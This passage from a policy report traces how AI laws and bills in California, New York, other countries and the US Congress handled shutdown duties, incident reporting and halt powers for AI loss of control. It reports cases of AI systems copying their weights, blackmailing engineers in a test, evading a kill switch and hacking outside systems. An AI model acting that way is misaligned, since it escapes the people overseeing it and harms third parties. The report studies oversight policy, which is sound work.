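Relying on the Act works only for the parts that affect the model. As a non-member, Switzerland has no right under the Act to see the incident reports that developers send to the AI Office. In the Zurich example, the AI Office might learn of the escape before the Swiss government did. Switzerland also has no vote when the EU delays or weakens its rules.

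A country could rely on the EU more actively. Schwab and colleagues describe Iradukunda's proposal that governments keep their own databases of serious incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share them with the AI Office. A country without enforcement powers could then prompt the Office to use its powers. But the EU, as the better-resourced partner, would probably choose the priorities and methods.

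Other countries can also read the safety frameworks that California makes developers publish, though not the confidential reports that go to the state's emergency office. If many governments rely on a few foreign laws, changes to those laws will affect people far outside the places that passed them. For example, if US federal law pre-empted California's, Swiss and Kenyan officials could lose information that their own countries had not required developers to provide.

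If most countries' AI laws omit loss of control because those countries have no frontier developer, we would expect loss-of-control provisions in countries that have one, or whose markets are too large for developers to leave. We would expect other countries to regulate how AI is used and rely on those laws for the rest. Canada could be a fairly good test case. If Cohere trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, Canada would have a frontier developer, while its market and legal tradition would be unchanged. The Canadian government should then become more willing to impose duties on developers if this explanation is right, but try harder to protect Cohere from them if competition is the better explanation.

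## Were control provisions drafted and then removed?

Earlier versions of bills can distinguish two explanations for why AI laws rarely address loss of control. If the laws inherited their form from data protection, no draft should have contained a provision on loss of control, because nobody would have thought to write one. If competition kept the provisions out, they should appear in early drafts and then be cut to spare companies the burden. Finished statutes would look the same in either case. California's bills are especially useful because its legislative committees publish analyses that show amendments line by line, along with letters from supporters and opponents.

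### California's shutdown duty of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced existing models had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so no model known at the time met the bill's threshold.

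Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and a written safety protocol describing when it would use that ability. The developer could not have put off this work until it had customers.

The June text contained other provisions on control:

- Developers would have had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Reportable incidents included the escape of a model's weights and a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". Nobody had to be hurt.
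- The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.
- Companies that run large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the machines that a customer was using to train such a model.

SB 1047 combined a shutdown duty, a reporting duty and a form of halt power. No enacted law, including the EU's, combines all three for frontier models.

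The shutdown duty caused the most trouble because developers of open-source models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them. An earlier definition of "full shutdown" covered every copy of a model, modified or not, on any machine held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, argued that this would hold developers responsible for uses they could not control and discourage them from releasing models openly. The committee responded by limiting the duty to the training run, the model itself and copies "controlled by a developer". It explained that a developer could build the shutdown ability into the hardware instead of the model.

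The change met the objection, but it probably weakened the duty in the case that mattered most. If the chip-design agent copied itself to rented machines, the bill would have treated the unmodified copy as a "derivative" of the model, and the duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer could then have argued that the duty did not cover the copy because the developer no longer controlled it. The earlier wording might have covered the copy if the rented machines belonged to a large enough cluster. The committee's published analysis does not discuss this point.

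Supporters mostly argued for the bill as a whole. The committee, which backed the bill, called its requirements "not onerous" and said that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. It began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of losing control of autonomous systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors, argued that Californians' safety and national security could suffer without a clear framework.

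Opponents objected to the liability and uncertainty the bill would create. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements vague and perhaps technically infeasible, and complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For any model large enough to be covered, those maximums were at least about $10 million and $30 million. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, expected the bill to entrench the largest companies. In the letters the committee quoted, no opponent claimed that a developer should be free to train a model it could not stop.

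In June 2024 the committee rewrote the shutdown duty to answer the objection about open-source models, but its amendments made the bill as a whole stricter. They required outside audits from 2028 and replaced a loose instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear prohibition.

### The veto message of September 2024

The legislature passed SB 1047 with the shutdown duty still in it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted his veto message at length in its analysis of Wiener's next bill. Newsom had three main objections. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said it did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical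 decisions or used sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he thought the bill's rules were not.

Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He presented harm to innovation as a result of regulating the wrong models. The reproduced passages do not mention the shutdown duty, so they do not show whether he disliked that provision or would have accepted it in a narrower bill.

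The message fits several explanations. Its request for empirical evidence supports the argument that governments lacked the knowledge to legislate. Its complaint about settings resembles the British ministers' preference for regulating AI at the point of use, and its remark about innovation suggests an economic motive.

Newsom's objections can be partly checked against SB 53, which he signed a year later. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, so it concentrates even more on the largest developers. It also addresses the setting in which a model is used little more than SB 1047 did. Trade associations pointed out the first inconsistency in their letters on SB 53, quoting the veto message and naming DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a small company with a capable model.

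Two of the three objections therefore apply about as well to the law Newsom signed as to the bill he vetoed. The evidence had changed, since a working group he appointed after the veto had reported in June 2025, and the duties were lighter, since SB 53 mostly required developers to publish and report. Newsom was not necessarily inconsistent, because a size threshold that is too crude for a ban on releasing models may be good enough for a duty to publish documents. But if that was his reasoning, the burden of the duties mattered more in 2024 than the scope he objected to in his veto message.

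### SB 53 from July to September 2025

SB 53 began as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. In July Wiener added rules for frontier developers, drawing on the report of Newsom's working group. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. It listed loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing.

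Legislators could not have overlooked loss of control, because the July analysis gives it its own passage. The passage describes a system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing, a model that put its own code on the computer meant for its replacement, and another that used blackmail in a test when it learned that engineers would replace it. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the extent of the risk and that there was still little evidence.

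On 8 July, the bill listed the capacity to "evade the control" of a developer or user among its dangerous capabilities but did not mention shutdown. The committee proposed an amendment on shutdown on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to it. The amendment changed the provision on how developers would respond to a critical safety incident, requiring them to state whether they had "the ability to promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled by" them.

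The amendment was much weaker than the duty in SB 1047. A developer could have complied by publishing that it could not shut down its models, and the committee twice noted that the amendment did not require developers to be able to. The committee's recorded reason for the amendment was that the bill concentrated on how developers would test for and reduce risks, which might not give the public a full view of what the systems could do. The committee excluded open-weight models because nobody can shut down a model that other people have already downloaded.

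Two other July amendments were relevant to control. One required developers to report when a model first reached a danger threshold they had set themselves. Evading control was one of the listed capabilities, so a developer with a threshold for it would have had to tell the state when a model first crossed that threshold, even if no accident had occurred. The other required yearly outside audits from 2030.

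The next version appeared on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed about a dozen ways amendments had narrowed the bill since July. The table shows the two versions beside the June 2024 text of SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Developer states whether it has it | None |
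| Court order to shut a model down | After harm or an imminent threat | None | None |
| Weights escape and nobody is hurt | Report in 72 hours if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Report in 15 days | No report |
| Loss of control damages property only | Report in 72 hours if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Report in 15 days | No report, unless the loss is catastrophic |
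| Model deceives its developer to get round controls | Report if it amounts to a listed incident | Report in 15 days | Report only if catastrophic risk materially rises |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | No specific duty | Report in 15 days | No report |
| Outside audit | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |

The third row shows how the main gap in the present law arose. Under either July version, a developer whose model copied its weights to an outside server would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, even if engineers had already deleted the copy and nobody was hurt. In September the drafters made death or bodily injury a condition for reporting such an incident. They also dropped property damage from the loss-of-control category and required proof of a materially higher catastrophic risk in the deception category.

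The committee gave one reason for the whole list, "to address opposition concerns". It did not name any company or legislator, or say which concerns led to which cuts. It described the change to the incident categories in a single line, as reducing them to events "that actually result in harm". In July, the same committee had justified its own amendments with several pages of arguments and quotations.

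The list of changes does not mention the shutdown disclosure either. The disclosure is missing from the September description of what developers had to publish and from the enacted law. The nearest entry, "simplifying disclosure requirements", may well cover it, since the detailed instruction on responding to incidents had been cut to a few words about identifying and responding to them. The committee had adopted the shutdown provision, and it was removed within eight weeks without a published reason of its own.

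The burden of the disclosure seems unlikely to have been the objection, because complying would have taken one sentence in a document that developers had to publish anyway. The answer might have been more awkward. A developer that answered no would have told the public that it could not stop its own model, while one that answered yes might have faced a penalty for a false statement if the shutdown later failed. This is only a guess about motive, and a drafter might have deleted the line while tidying a long list, without considering any of this.

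The opposing trade associations' letters do not show whether anyone asked for the amendment to be removed. Their first letter on the July text, dated 12 July, was written before the amendment existed, and their next responded to a version that no longer contained it.

The letters contain more about the incident categories. In July the Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the definitions vague and contradictory. They objected that a developer could not report on incidents involving models that other companies had modified, and asked the bill's author to "eliminate vague triggers". Requiring death or injury makes the trigger less vague, but it goes further than was needed to meet the objection. The bill could have excluded models modified by other companies and still covered escapes from a developer's own laboratory.

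It is also hard to reconcile with the report that the bill was meant to implement. In a passage the committee quoted in July, the working group praised reporting systems in other industries because they reveal near misses as well as accidents. By September the bill no longer covered most near misses.

In a letter attacking the control provisions directly, the Chamber of Progress called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and warned that the uncertainty could push AI development out of California or abroad. The clause on evading control nevertheless survived in the new definition of catastrophic risk, as did the duty to assess whether models might circumvent oversight during internal use. The cuts instead affected duties to report and to submit to checks. If doubt about the risk had driven the changes, the clause on evading control should have been among the first to be cut.

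Anthropic, the only frontier developer among the registered supporters, wrote in September that the bill relied on disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's effort. The earlier bill's shutdown duty was a mandate of this kind. Anthropic added that the new requirements would formalise what it and other leading companies already did.

The final stage left little time for objections. The committee heard the September text on 11 September, six days after the amendments, and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

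### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act passed both houses of the state legislature in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. It had no shutdown requirement, but its reporting requirement resembled the one in SB 1047. Developers had to report within 72 hours if a model's weights escaped or a model did something a user had not requested, and the event was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The bill also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The California committee noted penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

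Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of its text with language from California's law, including the condition that a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury to be reportable. They dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul's public reason was that New York and California should have a common standard while the federal government had none.

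That is a sensible reason for two states to use the same definitions, but it does not explain why they should use the narrower one. California had already chosen it because of opposition, according to the state's own record. Illinois then adopted nearly the same wording. One round of amendments in Sacramento thus determined what developers must report in three states.

### Canada, Australia, Brazil and Chile

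Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act did not mention loss of control. It came closest in giving the minister the power to stop the use of a dangerous system. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have extended the bill to general-purpose systems, but the parliamentary session ended and the bill lapsed before the committee had finished considering them. The government formed after the next election did not revive it. Nobody removed the stop power or argued against it in particular.

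Australia came closer to a rule that mentioned control. In September 2024 the government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, the fifth of which would have required organisations to enable human control or intervention so that people could oversee a system meaningfully. This is a human oversight duty, and it assumes that the system accepts intervention. But the government also proposed to apply the guardrails to general-purpose models, so the duty would have applied closer to the development stage than most human oversight duties do.

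The Australian government published a voluntary standard alongside its proposed mandatory guardrails, and the two were nearly the same. In December 2025 its National AI Plan relied on existing laws and regulators instead, and the mandatory version went no further. The government's stated reason was that Australia already had strong technology-neutral laws to build on. Earlier that year the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked existing law for gaps. Human control remains in guidance that no organisation has to follow.

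The Brazilian and Chilean bills are both pending, so neither has a final text to compare with earlier drafts. Neither includes loss of control among the risks that must be assessed before release, and nothing in their published history suggests that an earlier version did.

### The tally

A provision can be missing because nobody raised it, a government declined a request for it, somebody drafted it and then dropped it, or lawmakers left the matter to another instrument. The table groups the seven cases by these reasons.

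| Case | Text on loss of control | What happened to it | Reason given | Way it went missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Shutdown duty, reporting duty, court-ordered shutdown | Governor vetoed the bill | Scope, setting, lack of evidence | Drafted and dropped |
| California, SB 53 | Shutdown disclosure; reports of escapes without injury | Assembly amendments removed both; the rest became law | "Opposition concerns"; none for the disclosure | Drafted and dropped |
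| New York, RAISE Act | Reports of escapes without injury | Governor's amendments narrowed it | Common standard with California | Drafted and dropped |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails | Human oversight duty only | Government abandoned the mandatory version | Existing law | Left to another instrument |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | None; general stop power | Bill lapsed | End of the session | Never in the draft |
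| Brazil, PL 2338 | None | Bill pending | None needed | Never in the draft |
| Chile, AI bill | None | Bill pending | None needed | Never in the draft |

In three of the seven cases, a control provision was drafted and later dropped in whole or in part. In three others, no published draft contained one, and in the seventh, the government left a related rule to guidance. None of the seven is a clear refusal of a request for such a provision. Canada might have become one, but the parliamentary session ended before the committee could respond to Yoshua Bengio's warning.

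The count exaggerates how often lawmakers have drafted such provisions independently. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, and New York's bill borrowed from the first and ended up with the wording of the second. The American bills are better described as one family of texts from which drafters repeatedly removed control provisions. The seven cases are also the ones that attracted attention, and they cannot represent the many countries that have no AI bill. "Never in the draft" refers only to published drafts. Ministers in Canada and Australia settle early versions in confidence, so a clause that an official struck out before publication would not appear in the public record.

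The inheritance explanation predicts drafts without control provisions, which is what Canada, Brazil and Chile produced. It doesn't fit California, where the committee had read about models evading control and proposed a rule about it. The competition explanation predicts that lawmakers would draft control provisions and then cut them. This happened in California and New York, although opponents there complained more about liability, vagueness and paperwork than about foreign rivals. It didn't happen in Canada, Brazil or Chile, whose drafts had none to cut.

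### How far stated reasons can be trusted

This record is most reliable on changes of wording, because anyone can compare two dated versions of a bill. It is much less reliable on the reasons for those changes, partly because politicians may conceal their motives.

A governor has to justify a veto, but legislators can delete a provision from a bill in progress without giving a reason. Newsom's veto message discussed scope, settings and evidence at length, yet two of its objections did not stop him from signing SB 53. The shutdown disclosure was deleted without explanation. Historians who rely on stated reasons will therefore know more about vetoes than about unexplained amendments, which may remove just as much.

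The stated reason for an amendment can also leave unclear what people disagreed about. The September amendments were meant to address "opposition concerns", but that phrase could mean that opponents feared the expense, thought the risk imaginary or simply disliked the drafting, and their letters contain all three complaints. It is reasonable to conclude that industry pressure narrowed the reporting duty, since the committee all but said so, but the evidence is far from enough to conclude that any company wanted escapes kept secret.

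Official summaries also omit details. By September 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses was summarizing only the veto message's point about evidence and adaptability. It left out the complaint about large models, which was the part hardest to reconcile with the bill then before the Senate. Its analysis also quoted Wiener's office as saying that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General. The amended bill had already given that job to the Office of Emergency Services, as the analysis's own digest correctly noted, so the quotation evidently predated the amendment. Staff reuse passages from one analysis to the next, and a reader who relied only on the author's statement would be wrong about who receives the reports.

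## Did the incidents of 2026 change the laws?

The stated reasons for dropping control provisions from bills are weak evidence of the real ones, but the incidents of 2026 offer another test. If lawmakers left loss of control out of AI laws because they doubted the risk, strong evidence of it should lead to provisions. If they left it out because of competition, the same evidence should lead to bills that then stall. In July 2026 companies began to disclose that AI agents had broken into real systems without authorisation, and American legislators responded within days.

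By early December 2026, no legislature had responded to the incidents by enacting a shutdown duty or a halt power for frontier models. Congress had a handful of bills and drafts, and California had recommendations from a panel its governor had convened. Some of these proposals predate the incidents.

### The disclosures

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the breach happened during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI prompted models to attempt advanced hacking to measure their ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack.

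Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch, got past several fail-safes and stopped only when people intervened manually. Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed its nineteen cases of unsanctioned action in July. By November, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The California news organisation CalMatters included governments and banks among the targets.

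The agent that ignored its kill switch fits the EU Code's definition of loss of control, because the means of stopping it proved unreliable. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's, because people did stop it. The damage was also small by the statutes' standards. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack under California's SB 53, since nobody was hurt.

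The public took the incidents seriously. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Sponsors and date | Who could order a halt | Trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
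|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran, 23 July | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, 23 July | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer and Lawler, 15 September | Nobody | None | Not enacted |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy in the Senate; Kean in the House, 24 September | The company, in Kennedy's bill | The company's own judgement | Fast track blocked in the Senate; not enacted |
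| Senate draft | Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, September | Federal government | A model is unsafe | Not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar, September | No order needed; the ban is in the bill | Superintelligence or advanced development | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic, shared privately by November | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Private draft |
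| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | California's governor, 18 November | State officials | An emergency that the company fails to contain | Recommendation |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In September 2025, ten months before the disclosures, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines loss of control broadly. The definition, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, covers systems that alter safety constraints without authorisation, pursue unintended goals or subvert shutdown mechanisms, as well as any system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Congress did not pass the bill.

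Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, used a similar list in the AI Kill Switch Act, probably modelled on the older definition. Their list is narrower because it includes disobedience only in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure, and it leaves out the final category of unpredictable behaviour. It adds one item, a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

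The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains four of the five kinds of loss-of-control provision and lacks only an assessment duty. It would apply to a company whose system cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year from outside customers. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require such companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. A company would then have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

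- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that nobody intended and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A federal appeals court could review the order later. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

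Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it had been written before Hugging Face announced anything. The drafting stamp on the published text is dated 13 July. The breach drew attention to the bill, and news reports treated the breach as its cause.

It is also uncertain whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that this one began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that an attack on another company's servers is outside the test wherever it began, and that one of the models involved was already public, while OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. The bill does not settle this, but one added sentence about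 tests that affect real systems outside the test would.

The chip-design agent fits Lieu's bill better. It was doing ordinary work when it copied its own weights, so if the company also sold the model, the department would receive a report and could order a shutdown. But the department could order only a company that meets the bill's revenue and sales tests to do this, and a firm that only rents out the machines normally would not meet them. California's SB 1047 had a clause for operators of large computing clusters, but Lieu's bill has no equivalent.

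As of late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted a vote before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Without one, he will have to introduce it again.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced their bill on the same day as Lieu's. It also began before the incidents, growing out of a June draft. Roll Call reported that a safety group had criticised the draft for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

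The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a wider duty to report than California's. Developers would have to report "loss of control" of a frontier model, or the theft or escape of its weights, even if no one was hurt. The drafters of California's SB 53 removed much the same coverage from that bill in September 2025. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, developers would have to report the escaped chip-design agent even if engineers deleted every copy within an hour. The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers and officials would have to agree on what counts.

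The halt power is narrower than Lieu's in one way and wider in another. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials could act before an accident happens and before a model is released, but they would need to connect the model to harm on that scale. It is debatable whether 700 agents attacking one company would have met the test.

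A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to court. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It contains no general shutdown duty, which Lieu's bill would add.

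The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire outside verifiers licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to set up the under secretary's office.

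Trahan's summary lists the Californian, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the pre-emption clause targets. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her rewritten version would spare stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

### The September bills and the Senate

The bills that followed Lieu's and Obernolte's were more varied. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes guidelines from the standards institute NIST on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines would help a company notice an unfamiliar agent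 on its network, but they would not require developers to be able to stop one.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. He gave recursive self-improvement as the worst case. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

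News reports said the Senate had blocked the bill, but there was no vote, and nobody knows how many senators would have supported it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and feared that an open-ended mandate would affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Neither of Paul's recorded reasons concerns China, and his offer of a study does not suggest that he thought the risk was imaginary. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

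WLRN also lists a revived AI safety bill from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. This is probably the draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes, based on a Reuters report. The draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The sponsors matter because Thune was the Republican majority leader and Cruz chaired the Senate commerce committee.

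Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, proposing to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one criterion in their definition of superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Under most bills, failing a shutdown test is a reason to report or suspend a model, but under this proposal it would help determine whether the model is legal at all.

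### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has shared its own draft federal bill, AEGIS, with members of Congress. The bill implements a policy framework that the company published in June, before the disclosures. Covered developers would test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

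Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

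Anthropic's draft names loss of control and accepts a power to order a halt, which no leading developer had offered in the pledges of 2023 and 2024. But nothing that had happened by November would have met its threshold for such an order. A threshold this high is easier to defend for an order that shuts down a company's main product than for a duty to file a report, and the draft applies it only to the order.

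### California's report of November 2026

Newsom published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after an executive order had convened four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with them and the Office of Emergency Services. Its main recommendations on control are these:

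- Developers of large systems would have to write shutdown protocols, submit them to verification and demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.
- State officials could order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report more of them.
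- The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors, and developers would disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development.

In the summer of 2025, an Assembly committee asked only that developers state whether they could shut down their models, and that requirement was dropped before SB 53 passed. The new proposal would require developers to prove that they can. The disclosure of computing power is also useful, because officials cannot cap self-improvement without some quantity to measure.

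The effect of the wider duty to report depends largely on whether it drops SB 53's condition of death or bodily injury. If the condition stays, a developer whose model escaped without hurting anyone would still not have to report the escape, so the shorter deadline would make no difference. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", which suggests that the condition might be dropped, but he has not committed to any wording.

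The report also recommends that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories they hope to work for again.

None of these recommendations is law, and legislators could not introduce bills on them until the legislature returned on 7 December. Newsom had signed two related measures shortly before. SB 813, which began in 2025, sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. These measures are the closest to an enacted response, but they concern who checks a model, and neither gives the state power to stop one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could also block some of the recommendations, because its pre-emption clause covers new state duties on auditing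 and incident reporting.

### Movement outside the United States

Britain took a small step in October, when its government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, but not halt them. South Korea's draft notification for operators above its computing threshold was already out for consultation in July, so the incidents did not prompt it. China had put loss of control into its guidance in 2025, and the amendment to its Cybersecurity Law had been in force since January 2026. Australia had decided in December 2025 to rely on existing law, and has published no measure suggesting that it has reconsidered.

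Less than five months had passed by December, too little time for most parliaments to draft a law, let alone pass one. But lack of time doesn't explain the contrast with the United States in proposals, which take only days to announce. For American legislators, the developers and disclosures were domestic, and there was an election that year. For legislators in Canberra or Seoul, the same events were security failures at foreign companies.

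### Objections to halt powers

Klaassen and Frazier write that the proposals leave unclear who decides, what the order shuts off and when it is justified. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly warns that a switch could cause economic harm if somebody triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards.

The proposals differ on when officials can act, and each approach has a drawback. Lieu would let them act only after an incident, so they could point to facts but would have to wait for it to happen. His list of incidents also includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer did not intend, which could describe fairly trivial errors, and the main safeguard against overreaction is the requirement that an order be proportionate. Obernolte and Trahan would let officials act on a forecast, but only a forecast of mass harm.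 Anthropic would add a judge, which protects the company against a careless or politically motivated order but takes longer.

How quickly officials can halt a model may matter less than whether they know which one to halt. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An official with unlimited powers would not have known during the attack whose model to halt. In an incident like this one, a halt power would work only if monitoring and fast reporting had first identified the source.

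Another objection is that a model may already exist in places the switch does not control. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This objection is decisive for open-weight models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act as written would not affect them, and Lieu calls them a difficult problem because a company cannot work on a model after releasing it onto the internet.

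The objection is weaker for models whose weights stay with the developer, as a government action in June 2026 had already shown. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on one of them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access later that month. A developer can therefore withdraw a closed model from all its users, but it could not stop an escaped copy this way, because no customer account controls the copy.

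That episode also changes the argument about whether the government should have the power to halt a model, because the government had in effect already done so, a month before the first kill-switch bill and without any statute written for the purpose. Someone who fears political misuse of that power might reasonably prefer the FRONTIER Act, with its written findings, expiry dates and court review, to export controls that an administration can impose and lift as it chooses.

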